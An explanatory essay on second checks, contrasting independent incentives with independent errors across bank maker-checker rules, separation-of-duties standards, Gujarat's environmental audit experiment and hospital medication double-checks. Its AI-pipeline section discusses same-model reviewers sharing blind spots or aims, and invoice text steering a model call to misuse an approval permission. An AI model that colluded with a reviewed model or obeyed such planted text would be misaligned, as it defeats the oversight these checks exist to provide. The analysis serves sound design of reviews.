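# Independent incentives and independent errors in AI pipelines

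## What a second check protects against

A second check is an arrangement in which one party's work takes effect only after another party has examined it. For example, a clerk receives an invoice for 4,800 and enters the amount and the supplier's bank details in the payment system. The bank receives an instruction to pay only after a second employee has compared the entry with the invoice and approved it. Banks call this maker–checker, or the four-eyes principle. Hospitals and engineering firms have their own versions, and so do people who build software out of AI models, who often use one model call to write something and another to review it.

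A bad payment can get past the second employee in two ways. The first is collusion, in which maker and checker act together to pass something the rule exists to stop. For example, the clerk forges an invoice to send money to a friend, and the approver knowingly approves it in return for a share. The second is a common cause, which is one source that makes several components of a system fail together. Suppose both employees are honest and careful, and a Canadian supplier sends a real invoice in Canadian dollars but doesn't name the currency. The office manual tells staff to treat unmarked amounts as pounds, so the clerk enters pounds. The approver learnt the job from the same manual and therefore finds that the entry matches the invoice.

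Replacing the approver may fix either failure, depending on the replacement. A stranger with no share in the forgery has no reason to approve it, but will still overpay the Canadian supplier if they studied the same manual. An approver who trained at another firm may well question the currency, but will still approve the forgery if the clerk has offered them a share.

*Independence of incentives* holds when the checker gains nothing from letting the maker's fault pass and shares no aim with the maker that would favour doing so. Bribery is the crudest way to break this independence, but a shared aim can also break it. For example, an approver whose bonus depends on how many payments the office clears by Friday shares an aim with a clerk who cuts corners, even if the two have never discussed it.

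*Independence of errors* means that the checker is no more likely to be wrong on an item when the maker is wrong on it. Say the clerk misreads 10% of invoices and the approver, working alone, would misread 20%. If their errors are independent, both misread the same invoice 2% of the time (0.10 × 0.20). If both misread it 6% of the time, the approver misreads 60% of the invoices that the clerk got wrong, three times the approver's usual rate, probably because the two share some cause of error. A mediocre approver who misreads different invoices from the clerk can catch more of the clerk's mistakes than an excellent one who misreads only a few, if those few are ones the clerk also misreads.

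### Separation of duties and its stated purposes

Separation of duties, or segregation of duties, is the rule that no one person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. Writers commonly treat it as a defence against dishonesty. *A framework for separation of duties in an SAP R/3 environment* describes the rule as "aimed primarily at reducing opportunities for fraudulent activities". If that is right, the rule isn't designed to do much for the Canadian invoice. The texts that shaped the rule and those that now prescribe it mostly support this description, but several also include errors among the things the rule guards against.

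In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that guard stored information. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys. "No single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to compromise the information. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. The principle protects against a single accident, such as one key-holder losing a key, but if both key-holders make the same mistake, the lock will open. Elsewhere in the paper, Saltzer and Schroeder define protection so that it "excludes features usable only for mistake prevention", and they discuss limiting the damage from "an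 accident or error" under a different principle, least privilege, which says that every program and every user should have only the access that the job requires.

David Clark and David Wilson gave the rule a wider purpose in a 1987 paper on security in commercial computing. Botha and Eloff summarise it in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*. They say an organisation divides a process into steps and gives each step to a different person so that the computer's records match the real things they represent. A stock record can fail to match the stockroom because somebody stole a crate or because somebody miscounted, so this purpose covers both theft and error.

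Botha and Eloff (2001) give the primary objective of separation of duty as "the prevention of fraud and errors", but their scheme deals mostly with fraud. In their running example, a stock controller prepares a requisition, a buyer turns it into a purchase order, an accountant checks that funds are available, and a large order then goes to the accounts payable manager for approval. An administrator marks certain permissions, users, roles and tasks as conflicting, meaning that "the risk of fraud increases" unless somebody controls how they combine. Conflicting users are people who "may stand to gain by conspiring", such as two brothers, who should not be able to approve each other's orders. Two strangers who both learnt that unmarked amounts are in pounds could make the same error, but they do not conflict in this sense, so the software would let either approve the other's order.

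US federal agencies take their security controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its entry on separation of duties, AC-5, names "abuse of authorized privileges" and "malevolent activity without collusion" but does not mention errors. An older wording, preserved in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, said the purpose was to "eliminate conflicts of interest" and also referred to fraud without collusion. Separation of duties raises the number of dishonest people needed for a fraud from one to two, so two people who collude can still commit it.

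The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, is less consistent. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), commonly known as the Green Book, applies from fiscal year 2026. In its list of common controls, GAO recommends dividing duties "to reduce the risk of error, misuse, or fraud". A few pages later, in the paragraphs that explain the requirement, error has dropped out: segregation of duties "helps prevent fraud, waste, and abuse", and the stated obstacle to complete protection is collusion between employees. (Waste can of course come from carelessness as well as dishonesty, so the change of wording does not exclude honest faults altogether.)

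The White House's Office of Management and Budget disputes the Green Book's standing, and its circular on internal control (OMB, 2026) describes GAO's views as "not binding on the Executive Branch". The circular still lists separation of duties among the commonly used controls. It defines this as "the division of key tasks and responsibilities" among employees and units, and the most specific purpose it gives is avoiding "unintended events". Both offices have other controls for catching honest mistakes. OMB's list has a separate entry for verification, which covers whether a transaction is complete and accurate, and GAO's controls include validation rules that detect erroneous values before processing.

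The rule that a second person must check the work can fairly be described as mainly, but not only, about fraud. Its wording supports this, since it requires only that the checker be someone other than the maker. The checker need not have learnt the work elsewhere, consult another source, or work out a figure before seeing the maker's. A second person still gives some protection against error, because two people rarely mistype the same digit. Mistakes of understanding are harder to catch this way, because colleagues share manuals, training and habits.

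Barings, a London merchant bank, is the standard example of what can happen without the rule. Nick Leeson was the head trader of its Singapore futures subsidiary and also ran the back office that processed the paperwork for his trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) describes how this let him trade without authority and then alter the records to hide it from London. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told the House of Commons that Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and that the bank had failed to act on it (Hansard, 1995). Barings collapsed in February 1995 with losses of £827 million, which the Reserve Bank of Australia puts at £927 million including the cost of closing his positions.

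### Design diversity

Engineers have a separate tradition for dealing with shared mistakes, called design diversity, which means building the same function in different ways so that one fault does not affect every copy. If a manufacturer runs the same program on three computers, the system survives the breakdown of one computer, but a fault in the program will produce the same wrong figure on all three. In the classic form of design diversity, separate teams each write a program from one specification, and another program compares the outputs and takes the majority. The NIST catalogue that contains AC-5 also includes a similar measure for files that cross from one security domain to another. An agency can inspect the files with two filters, which count as independent if each has "a different code base and supporting libraries", for instance two image filters built on libraries from different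 vendors. The two entries do not refer to each other. The filter entry does not address who might gain from a bad file, and a dishonest programmer with access to both filters could plant the same hole in each. Diversity also does not guarantee independent errors. Every team can misread an ambiguous specification, and some inputs are hard for everyone, so separately written programs may still fail together more often than chance would predict.

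### What each kind of independence is worth

In an invented example, a writer produces 1,000 items and a reviewer checks every one. The writer makes honest mistakes on 100 items (10%). A reviewer with independent errors misses 20% of those mistakes, so 20 escape. A reviewer who shares the writer's blind spots misses 60%, so 60 escape. The writer also submits 10 items (1%) that are deliberately wrong. A reviewer who shares the aim of getting them through passes all 10, while a reviewer with independent aims misses 20%, so 2 escape.

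| Reviewer | Honest mistakes that escape | Deliberate wrongs that escape | Total out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots, shared aim | 60 | 10 | 70 (7%) |
| Independent errors, shared aim | 20 | 10 | 30 (3%) |
| Shared blind spots, independent aims | 60 | 2 | 62 (6.2%) |
| Independent errors, independent aims | 20 | 2 | 22 (2.2%) |

Starting from the worst reviewer, making errors independent removes 40 escapes and making incentives independent removes 8. This gap depends on assuming that honest mistakes are ten times as common as deliberate wrongs and on counting every escape equally, so it doesn't by itself justify spending the whole budget on independent errors. If a deliberate wrong does five times as much harm as an honest mistake, the two kinds of independence prevent the same amount of harm (8 × 5 = 40). If it does fifty times as much, independent incentives prevent ten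 times as much harm as independent errors. Real offices seldom know these figures. They can estimate their rate of honest mistakes reasonably well, because suppliers and customers complain about mistakes, but they learn of a deliberate wrong only when somebody detects it.

The table's main weakness is that it also treats the two columns as unrelated. An honest reviewer misses only 2 of the 10 deliberate wrongs if the writer places them without regard to what the reviewer checks. But a clerk who has worked in the office for a year knows that nobody there queries a missing currency, and will put the false payment in an entry without one. If all 10 deliberate wrongs land in a known blind spot, the honest reviewer passes all 10, so independent incentives give no protection against them, and the total in the third row rises from 62 to 70. Independent errors make blind spots harder to find, because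 the writer can no longer infer them from training shared with the reviewer. A writer who sees which items come back can still learn them by trial and error, and the total in the last row then rises from 22 to 30.

Frequent honest mistakes also make deliberate ones easier to deny. If 60 ordinary errors slip through in a batch, a clerk who planted one on purpose can say it was an honest mistake too.

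### The parts of an AI pipeline

The same questions arise for AI systems. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how it behaves. During training, a long automatic process adjusts these numbers using large amounts of data. They then stay the same until the developer trains the model further. The context is everything the model receives on each call, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and any tool results. An ordinary model keeps nothing between calls except what the surrounding software saves and puts back into the context.

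A role prompt is text in the context that assigns a model a role, such as writer, critic or auditor, without changing its weights. A pipeline is a chain of calls in which one call's output is the next one's input. Developers often call a model an "agent" when it works through a series of calls with a role and some tools.

A developer could turn the accounts office into a pipeline in an afternoon. One model call reads the invoice and drafts a payment order. A second call receives the invoice, the draft and a role prompt such as "you are a careful auditor", and answers "approve" or "reject". Ordinary software then makes the payment only if the answer is "approve". On a diagram, the two calls look just like the clerk and the approver.

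In the simplest version, however, both calls go to the same model, which removes much of the independence an office gets by default when it hires two people. Two employees have different schooling and careers, so their errors are somewhat independent, and each has their own salary and reputation to lose, so their incentives are too. Two calls to one model share every weight and can differ only in their context and in the randomness that developers usually build into word choice. If training left the model prone to read unmarked amounts as pounds, both calls are prone to it, much as both employees were when they shared a manual. Whether the two calls also share an aim is harder to say, because it depends on where a model's aims come from and how far a prompt can change them.

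A shared tendency does not necessarily appear on every call. The auditor prompt may lead the model to consider the currency when the drafting prompt did not, and then the second call catches the mistake even though both calls use the same weights. One has to measure how often this happens. The shared weights still matter for the comparison with the office because they are a possible common cause of errors in every such pipeline from the start.

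### Instructions, information and permissions

People who build pipelines often say they have divided the roles. This can mean at least three different arrangements, and a pipeline may have any of them without the others.

Different instructions means each call gets its own role prompt. The drafting call's task is to prepare the order, and the reviewing call's is to find fault with it.

A developer can give the calls different information, for example by giving the reviewing call the invoice and the finished draft but not the reasoning behind it. A reviewer that reads a plausible argument that the amount must be in pounds may well accept it, whereas one that starts from the invoice alone has a chance of noticing that the currency is missing. Withholding information can also do harm. If the supplier's contract specifies the currency and only the drafting call has the contract, the reviewing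 call cannot detect that the draft is wrong. The older wording of AC-5 in Open Security Architecture already called for dividing information, since it required software to prevent any user from having all the "authority or information access" needed for a fraud.

Two calls have different permissions when the software lets one do things that it does not let the other do. Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read a file as opposed to writing to it. In the payment pipeline, the developer could give the drafting call no way to release money, and have the bank accept only orders that carry a credential the software attaches after the review.

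Computer security texts base separation of duties on permissions. Botha and Eloff describe an accounts payable manager, Tom, who sometimes acts as a buyer. Tom can approve purchase orders as a manager, but he should not have that permission while he is creating one as a buyer. The administrator can prevent some conflicts in advance by never giving one person both roles (static separation). Others depend on what has already happened in a given case, so the software has to check for them during the work (dynamic separation). When Tom's order reaches the approval step, the system looks up who created it and leaves him off the list of possible approvers, so the control doesn't rely on Tom to remember which role he is in.

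A role prompt by itself changes a model's instructions but not its permissions. A developer can write "you are the buyer, and you must not approve orders", and a good model will usually comply. But if the software has given that call access to the approval function, the call can still use it, either because the model misjudged the situation or because text hidden in an invoice steered it there. The word "role" makes this easy to overlook, because in access control a role is a bundle of permissions, and changing roles changes what a person can do. NIST accepts a change of role in place of a change of account only where it gives "the same degree of assurance in the change of access authorizations". A prompt alone gives no such assurance, though it can accompany a real change of permissions, and in a well-built pipeline it would. NIST applies least privilege to both users and the processes that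 act on their behalf, so the principle extends to AI agents.

Permissions can guarantee that a second check takes place, but not that the checker has independent incentives or makes independent errors. If the drafting call and the reviewing call both misread the invoice amount as pounds, the order will still get its credential and the bank will pay. If an approver is taking a share of a clerk's fraud, even software that strictly prevents the clerk from approving payments won't stop it.

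Workflow software enforces the rule that nobody may approve their own order by comparing the two users' accounts. A developer who gives the drafting agent one account and the reviewing agent another will pass this check, even if both agents run on the same model. AC-5 refers to "different individuals or roles" and leaves each organisation to decide which duties need separating, so it doesn't settle whether two accounts are enough when the model is the same. The rule about the brothers is more relevant, because it covers people who have separate accounts but may be too closely connected for one to check the other. An administrator could enter the two agents as conflicting users too. But Botha and Eloff wrote their test for a conflict with people in mind. Users conflict if they stand to gain by conspiring, so the test would miss two agents that had no incentive to conspire but read every invoice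 the same way.

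## Environmental auditors in Gujarat and who pays them

A factory and the auditor it pays can have as strong a shared interest as Botha and Eloff's two brothers, even if they never discuss it. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report them to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Until 2015 each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment, run with the Board, that measured how much this conflict of interest distorted the readings and what happened when the auditors' incentives changed.

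### The ordinary system

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of its wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the Board the following February. After a bad report, the Board could close the plant or have its electricity cut off. About a tenth of the plants in the study had lost a utility connection in the year before the study began.

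The High Court of Gujarat, which had ordered the scheme, set standards for the auditors' competence. Each team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to be recertified by the Board every two years. The court also limited a team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years at any one plant. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate. But each plant still chose its auditor and negotiated the fee, so a firm known for leniency could expect more work.

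Audit prices suggest that many auditors did not even take the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. A plant that only wanted a favourable report had no reason to pay for laboratory tests, and an auditor who skipped them could offer a lower price.

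### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence comes from suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were between 112.5 and 150 milligrams. When the researchers sent other technicians to measure the same plants, only 19% of the readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

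Poor skill would not produce this pattern. A careless technician gets some readings too high and others too low, and a badly calibrated instrument shifts all of them in the same direction. Neither kind of error is related to the legal limit of 150. Somebody who makes up a figure to help a plant pass will choose one below 150, but probably not far below, because a spotless report on a dirty plant might attract attention.

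The technicians' measurements did not cluster below the limit, which counts against two innocent explanations for the clustering in the auditors' reports. Plants might clean their emissions just enough to comply, since cleaning costs money, or the authorities might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In both cases, the true emissions would also cluster below the limit.

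The technicians also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. A reading of 140 doesn't help a clean plant, so the wish to please customers can't fully explain the false readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to sample the gas properly and document a very low one. The ordinary system therefore rewarded auditors for saving themselves work as well as for protecting polluters.

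### What the researchers changed

The researchers started from a list of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked out 633 that appeared to need an audit and, in 2009, chose half of these at random for a new system. When more detailed information showed that some plants did not need an audit, the researchers dropped them from both groups by the same criteria. This left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one.

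The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- **Rechecks.** Technical staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, for the same pollutants and at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges held certificates for a different class of plant, so they did not compete for this work.
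- **Reward for accuracy.** From the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

In the first year, auditors faced no stated consequence if a recheck contradicted their readings. They may still have expected the Board to stop giving them work, or take away their certificates, if their readings kept coming out too low.

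### The effect on the auditors and the plants

Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of plants in both groups. The auditors at the ordinary plants did not know that this could happen. Adding up the regression estimates in the paper gives approximately these shares, for all pollutants together:

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Recheckers' readings within the limit | Gap |
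|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Duflo and colleagues treat the gap as the rate of false reports of compliance. The new system cut this rate by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have biased the comparison. When the researchers reweighted the results to allow for this, the reduction was still 19 points. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors under the new system placed 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

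Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so each can be compared with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. Its staff and training did not change between plants, so this is good evidence that the firms already had the skill to report high readings. Comparing each firm's readings with the rechecks gives weaker evidence, because there were far fewer data. The discrepancy was still smaller under the new system, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

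In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) also found that some auditors performed well before the reform, despite the low overall quality. They think these auditors stayed in business by using their good reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator. If so, the conflict of interest affected good auditors too, though the evidence for this is imprecise.

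More accurate audits were followed by lower pollution. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings of a pollutant vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose water received no further treatment, while the legal limit for the pollutant was 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%.

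Most of this reduction came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The estimate for air pollution was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from no change. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, which were still far above it. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the Board's penalties. When an inspection found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. An honest report was therefore unlikely to bring a severe penalty for a plant slightly over the limit. The average depends heavily on a few extreme readings at ordinary plants, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction. The researchers argue against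 capping them because these plants had long records of violations.

### Separating the paymaster from the rechecks

The new system changed how auditors were chosen and who paid them, and it added rechecks at the same time. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed. They had too few plants to test every part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without rechecks, a plant could still bribe the auditor assigned to it, and an auditor could take the higher fee without doing the measurements. With rechecks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. If the fee did not cover the cost of an audit, even an auditor with no ties to the plant would be tempted to skip the sampling.

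When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and they introduced it by showing auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. Seeing the scores may have made some auditors more careful regardless of the money.

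The best clue about the effect of rechecking comes from the ordinary plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. After the colleges began visiting these plants too, auditors reported more accurately at them if one of their clients had recently been rechecked. Fear of another recheck may have been enough to change their behaviour. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it does not show how long the effect would last in a market where leniency still brought in business.

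In Gujarat, rechecks gave auditors an incentive to be accurate, as well as finding wrong readings. Unlike the approver in an accounts office, the colleges examined only one reading in five, but auditors didn't know which ones, so they had a reason to be careful with all of them. This only works if the recheckers also have independent incentives. The researchers warn that the results could fade in the long run if recheckers began colluding with auditors.

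A later study from Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian towns must have an auditor review their budgets, and until 2011 the town council, where the mayor has a majority, picked the auditor. Under a new law, each town switched to an auditor drawn at random from a list when its current auditor's three-year term ended. The law did not change the auditors' tasks or the rules on their pay. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used data on 5,603 municipalities to compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because the towns collected over 20% more property tax.

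This is good evidence that taking away the choice of auditor can matter even when the pay rules stay the same. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances and had no independent rechecks of the audits, so the study doesn't show that the auditors' reports became more truthful. The draw also cut auditors' local ties and their chances of reappointment at the same time. The share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Skill still mattered, since in a later version of the paper Vannutelli reports larger effects where the auditors had more expertise.

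### Whether the reforms lasted

Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that funded the study, the new rules include random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions the accuracy bonus. J-PAL reports that plants now pay for the audits again, at a fixed cost. This may not matter much, because a plant that can't choose the auditor or change the fee has little leverage over the auditor, but nobody has tested this arrangement against the central fund.

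According to Vannutelli, Italy partly reversed its reform in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the power to choose the head of their audit committee. In India, by contrast, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that call for random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave the audit fee to later guidelines, and they still list audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company under audit, among an auditor's functions. It is too early to judge the results, because the ministry chose a body to run the scheme only in March 2026 and, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the application forms for auditors are still to come.

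### Errors that honest auditors share

The colleges that did the rechecks used the same technology and standard procedures as the auditors. This made the comparison fair, but a fault in the method would affect both readings, and the bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the recheck. Suppose a common type of instrument reads 20% too low and a plant's chimney gas contains 170 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. An honest auditor reports 136. The college also finds 136, so the auditor earns a good accuracy score and the plant passes. An auditor who used a better instrument and correctly reported 170 would score worse and might lose part of the fee.

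The finding about false reports still holds, because a fault that affects auditors and recheckers equally cannot explain why their readings differed so much under the ordinary system, or why the difference shrank under the new one. But the experiment measured independence of incentives and could not detect errors common to both sides.

India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later found what looks like an error of this kind. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers 26 environmental audits from 2017–18 and 2018–19, when the Board was already assigning the auditors. Only six of them gave the emission load, the total quantity of a pollutant that a plant releases. Five of those six were wrong, all because the auditors had measured sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in parts per million and had not converted the figures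 to milligrams per cubic metre before calculating the load.

One part per million of sulphur dioxide is nearly three milligrams per cubic metre, so using the unconverted number would make a plant look cleaner than it was. But this seems more likely to have been a mistake than deliberate, because the auditors had little reason to understate the load. The state government told CAG that its limits applied to a pollutant's concentration and not to its load, so a lower load would not have saved a plant from a penalty. CAG names the five plants but not their auditors, so one firm may have made the same mistake five times, or several firms may have learnt the same faulty method.

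## Double-checking medicines in hospitals

A nurse who checks a colleague's medicines has much less reason to approve a bad result than an auditor paid by the factory being audited, because neither nurse gains anything if a child receives the wrong dose. But both nurses can make the same mistake, so hospital double-checking is a good case for studying what happens when checkers are honest but their errors are not independent.

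Incentives also play a part in these checks. Two busy nurses both want to finish the medicine round, which may lead them to check hastily. Hospitals also use double checks to stop staff from stealing controlled drugs such as opioids, a purpose much closer to separation of duties. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, and found that every one required a double check for at least some controlled drugs. However, the studies below counted mistakes, not thefts.

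### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription and the medicine without knowing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second something that may steer the result. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, warns against priming. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* (2019) gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

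Suppose the prescription calls for 6 units, in poor handwriting, and the first nurse reads it as 5. The second nurse sees 5 units in the syringe and agrees, but has only compared the syringe with what the first nurse said, so nobody has checked the reading of the prescription. Even a second nurse who looks at the prescription now expects a 5 and is more likely to read the handwriting that way, which psychologists call confirmation bias. One medication safety officer who answered a survey by Halligan and colleagues suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" A colleague can answer the first question with a nod, but has to read the label to answer the second.

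Priming makes the second nurse's judgement less independent of the first's, so the double-check catches fewer errors. Suppose the first nurse gets 10 doses in 100 wrong, and a second nurse working independently would miss 30% of those errors. Three wrong doses would then reach patients. If the second nurse instead hears the first nurse's dose and half the time accepts it without further thought, an average of 6.5 wrong doses would reach patients. If the second nurse always accepts it, all 10 would.

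A rule against priming changes only what the second nurse knows. The nurses' incentives stay the same, because they still have the same employer, pay and concern for the patient. An organisation can therefore make errors more independent just by withholding information, as some developers do when they don't show an AI reviewer the conversation that produced the work.

Withholding information does not remove causes of error that affect both nurses directly. If a manufacturer sells two drugs in nearly identical boxes, both nurses can mistake one for the other. ISMP calls mistakes exogenous when they arise from conditions such as poor labels or unclear instructions, and warns that even independent checks often fail to catch them. Endogenous mistakes arise within one person, such as a calculation error, and a second nurse who repeats the calculation will rarely make the same error. The distinction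 is plausible, but ISMP does not give separate detection rates for the two kinds.

### What nurses did on the wards

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The observers recorded each medicine and dose, and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the patients' charts. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except mistakes of timing. Because the observers recorded what patients actually received, double checks that worked would lower the measured error rate.

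Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines. It barred nurses from sharing details before or during the check, and included a flow chart of the two roles. Of the 3,563 doses that needed such a check, 36 (1.0%) received one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, and the remaining 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
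|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete double check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Of these, independent | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double check. Where policy required a double check, the researchers found no significant difference in the number of errors or their potential severity. Since almost all of the double checks were primed, the comparison is in effect between primed checks and single checks.

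The result is weaker evidence that double-checking fails than it first appears. The comparison group contained only 231 doses, some of which had been partly double-checked. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase, so the data rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), which argues for an end to mandatory double-checking, goes further than this interval supports when it says that recent studies have "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" from the practice as nurses perform it.

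When policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a double check, double-checked administrations had fewer and less serious errors. Most of the difference came from wrong doses, which occurred 17.3 times per 100 administrations with a double check and 29.0 times without. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming may not make a second check worthless. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a double check, which suggests that many asked because they were unsure. Unlike a nurse who asks only because a rule requires it, a nurse who is worried about a calculation shows a colleague where a mistake is most likely.

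But an observational study cannot show that the optional checks caused the improvement. Nurses decided which doses got a second check, and they chose one more often when they were not multitasking. A nurse with time to find a colleague may also have had time to prepare the medicine carefully, which would make checking look more effective than it is. Checking could also look less effective than it is, if nurses asked for help with the doses they were most likely to get wrong. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but they could not account for everything that leads a nurse to ask for help. The study also could not show whether making checks independent helps, because it contained only 43 independent checks and the researchers had to pool them with the primed ones.

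Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and the required checks used around 133 nurse-hours daily, which cost roughly A$2.7 million a year. These figures exclude the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague.

Vague rules may make independent checks rarer in some places, but they can't explain why they were so rare in Sydney. In England, 63% of the policies that Halligan and colleagues examined required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do this or why it matters. Many staff also don't see the point of independence. In a 2016 study cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners considered it essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), also identifies interruptions,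 heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse as obstacles. Under those conditions, a quick primed check is easier to manage than an independent one.

### A trial of independent checks

Westbrook and other colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in March 2026, in which nurses did check independently. It took place in simulated wards, so the researchers could plant errors in the medicines and know how many there were to find. The 82 nurses came from two children's hospitals and worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Every pair used both single-checking and independent double-checking, and the researchers randomised the order of the two systems and the sets of medicines. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

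| Nurses | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double check | Relative change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 11% more |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 2% fewer (not significant) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 26% more |

A second, independent nurse therefore helped overall, but only the experienced nurses benefited. They had more room to improve because they found fewer errors than their junior colleagues when checking alone. Double-checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

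The trial compared two independent nurses with one nurse. It did not include primed pairs, so the 11% is the gain from adding an independent checker, and primed pairs might have achieved some of it too. Independent checks improved detection in the trial, while primed checks had no clear effect on errors in the Sydney wards, which suggests that independence matters. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to say how much of the contrast comes from priming. The Sydney study counted errors that reached real patients during a working day, while the trial counted planted errors that nurses noticed in a simulation.

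The pairs also missed more than they would have if the two nurses' misses had been independent. Nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of the planted errors. At that rate, two nurses whose misses were independent would both miss the same error 11.4% of the time (0.337 × 0.337). The pairs missed 22.3%, about twice as many. Some of the excess probably came from errors that were hard for anybody to spot, and no rule about sharing information would change that.

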